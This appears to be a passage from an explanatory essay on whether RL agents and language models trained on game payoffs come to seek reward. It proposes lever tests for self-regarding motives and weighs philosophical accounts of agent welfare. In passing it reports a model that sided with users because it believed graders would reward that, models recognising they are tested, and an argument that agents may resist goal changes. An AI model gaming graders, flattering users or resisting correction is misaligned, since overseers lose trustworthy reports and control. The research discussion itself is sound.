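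*Physics of RL* similarly concludes from a toy model that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at first. This is probably because such reasoning can be reinforced across many tasks. In 1,000 training episodes spread over 100 tasks, a habit that helps with one task gets about 10 chances to grow stronger, while a general habit of working out what earns reward and doing it can get up to 1,000.

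*Redwood Research's Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally well. In its behavioural selection model, Redwood Research uses "motivation" in a weak sense, to mean a description of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions. An AI's tendency to close every bracket it opens would count. By that standard, an agent trained on its own reward has motives as soon as its behaviour is regular, but those motives need not involve representing a goal.

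### What carries over to gridworlds

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest differ from o3 in ways that make reward-seeking less likely. They typically start from random weights, so they have no prior concept of reward or of a grader. They usually train on a single game, where training can reinforce the habit of heading for apples as often as any more general strategy. Most also receive no reward as input when they choose an action, but the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues observe running sums of everyone's rewards.

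The method of Højmark and colleagues can't answer the question either, because it needs a model that can form beliefs from documents. Their results show that some large networks learn to track what earns reward, but not whether small ones do. The trait experiment is more directly relevant because its policy was even simpler than a gridworld agent's. It suggests looking for goals that happened to coincide with reward during training, such as green objects or a certain corner of the map.

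A gridworld agent could still have a motive in a modest sense. If its network represents where the apples are and uses this to find new routes when walls block the old ones, then apples are plausibly its goal, and the reward led it to acquire that goal.

### Language models trained on game payoffs

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared training on the model's own payoffs with training on two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, and the deontological reward penalizes the model for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

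With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the utilitarian reward is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when only one player cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. The deontological reward is unusual among prosocial designs because it ignores payoffs and depends only on what the model does and what its partner did before.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a "selfish" strategy it had learned by training on its own payoffs. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games the model had not trained on.

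Transfer of this kind can help distinguish a motive from a habit if the two would lead to different choices in the new game. Suppose a model has learned from its own payoffs to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then plays one round of the Stag Hunt with a partner that it knows will cooperate. Defecting earns it 3 and cooperating earns 4. If it defects, it has carried over its habit at the expense of its own payoff. If it cooperates, it may have learned to look for the higher payoff.

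The moral rewards can be told apart in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The total is 7 after that defection and 6 after mutual cooperation. A model that had learned to maximise the total would therefore defect against a cooperator, while one that had learned not to betray a cooperator would not. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, both would behave the same way with a cooperative partner. The test is more convincing if it also changes the names and order of the actions, because a model may have learned only to prefer a label.

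Researchers also call language models "selfish" when the models were not trained on the game's payoffs, as with the simulated players whose prompts assigned them an SVO angle. Such a model can defect without caring about the points, since it may be following the prompt or repeating what people tend to say about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Three tests for a self-regarding motive

A self-regarding motive is more specific than a motive to get reward, because the agent has to care that the reward goes to itself. The following proposed experiment could help distinguish these motives from each other and from habit.

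An agent can pull one of two levers. During training, the left lever gives it a reward of 3 and the right one gives it nothing. The researchers then freeze the network, because an agent that kept training would eventually adapt to any change in the rewards. They also need a way to tell the agent about such changes, such as coloured signs whose meaning it has learned in other games.

1. They move the reward of 3 to the right lever.
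2. They make the left lever pay 3 to another agent, while the right lever pays 1 to the agent itself.
3. They announce that another agent will receive the next 30 points this agent earns, unless it pays 2 to keep them.

| What guides the agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of pulling the left lever | Left | Left | Doesn't pay |
| Total reward, whoever gets it | Right | Left | Doesn't pay |
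| Its own reward | Right | Right | Pays |

No single test is enough. An agent with a fixed habit behaves the same way in the second test as one that values everyone's reward, and only the first test separates them. The first test resembles an experiment psychologists do with rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it and watch whether it still presses when no food arrives. A rat that stops at once was pressing to get the food, and one that carries on was probably acting from habit.

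The third test also has a weakness, because an agent can protect its reward for someone else's sake. A trustee, for example, will pay a lawyer to protect a charity's money. Turner similarly argues that an agent that cares about clearing trash has a reason to resist changes to its goals. The researchers would therefore have to make sure the agent could not use the 30 points for anything else it might want.

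These tests are hard to run on the agents in this field. Most gridworld agents have never learned what a sign about future rewards means, so a failure might only show that they didn't understand it. Many also see the map centred on themselves and can collect apples without representing which player they are. A language model can read a description of the test, but it may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. Instilling the relevant beliefs through documents, as they did, partly avoids this problem.

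### Is reward a "private signal of how good an experience was"?

Even an agent that passed all three tests might gain nothing from its reward. Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents use their own rewards to estimate each other's, come close to saying that an agent does gain from its reward. They describe a reward as an agent's "private signal of how good an experience was" and compare it to the feelings that people can't observe in one another.

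In reinforcement learning, "experience" means the record of what an agent observed, what it did and what happened next. In that sense the description is nearly correct, since the reward scores one entry in the record. In the ordinary sense, an experience is something that someone lives through and feels. The comparison with people depends on the ordinary sense, which the games don't support, because their rewards are only numbers that the game's code assigns to events such as eating an apple.

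The rewards are also "private" by experimental design. The researchers know every agent's reward and choose to withhold it from the other agents' training. Each agent's reward goes to the learning algorithm, not to the trained policy, which chooses actions from its observations alone.

### Pleasure, desire and consciousness

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and reward has different roles in the main accounts. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Reward would then be good for an agent only if the agent felt it as pleasure or it caused pleasure.

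The zero point of reward is often arbitrary, which is a reason not to equate positive reward with pleasure and negative reward with pain. If a designer subtracts 5 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives −2 instead of 3 and mutual defection gives −4 instead of 1, but the best choices stay the same. Mohamed and colleagues note that subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged. If the sign of the reward determined whether the agent felt pleasure or pain, the designer would have turned its pleasure into pain without changing what it was likely to learn or do.

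Perhaps pleasure corresponds to how far reward exceeds expectations. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) mentions the finding that the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, encodes this difference. If an agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation, the difference is 2 if it expected 1 and zero if it expected 3. On this view, agents that cooperated reliably would soon get no pleasure from it, because they would come to expect the reward. Turner doubts that pleasure and the difference are the same thing. The mathematics doesn't show which of these numbers, if any, an agent would feel.

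According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, what is good for a trained agent depends on what its policy aims at. If a Harvest agent wants apples, apples are good for it, even after training ends and nobody calculates a reward. If it wants reward, reward is good for it. If it has only habits, it has no desires to satisfy. If a prosocial learner wants others to have apples, it is good for the learner when they do, although many desire theorists would count only desires about the agent's own life.

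de Font-Reaulx raises a further difficulty, which concerns people and animals. In standard reinforcement learning, one number both updates the agent and serves as what it tries to obtain. If reward in people is an innate signal triggered by things like food and sex, it can do the updating, but then science and love are only means to more signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of people's final goals, such as their children's happiness, it is hard to explain how they learned those goals, because learning already requires something to aim at.

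De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Sugar may produce a strong reward signal even if the mind is trying to track healthy eating. Someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories can want it less without eating it first. On this view, a reward signal produced by pressing a button is misleading evidence, and a rational agent would discount it as it would an optical illusion.

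This account separates reward from what an agent aims at, but it doesn't explain what is good for the agent. De Font-Reaulx defines the value that a mind tracks by its role in guiding choices, and imagines a man, Kurt, who pursues holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy, but whether pursuing holiness makes his life better is a separate question.

The remaining disagreement is about consciousness. Hedonism requires it, because pleasure has to be felt. Some desire theorists think that a system has desires if its internal states guide its behaviour in the right way, whether or not it feels anything. Others hold that nothing can be good or bad for something that has no experiences.

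| Account of welfare | What would benefit a Harvest agent | What we would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Whether it feels anything, and what causes the feeling |
| Desire theory without consciousness | Getting what it aims at | Whether its network represents a goal in the right way |
| Desire theory with consciousness | Getting what it aims at, if it is conscious | Both whether it has a goal and whether it is conscious |

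A small network trained only to collect apples in a gridworld seems unlikely to be conscious, so its reward is probably neither good nor bad for it on the first and third accounts. On the second account, apples might be good for it in a minimal sense, but the reward would be good for it only if its policy had come to aim at reward.
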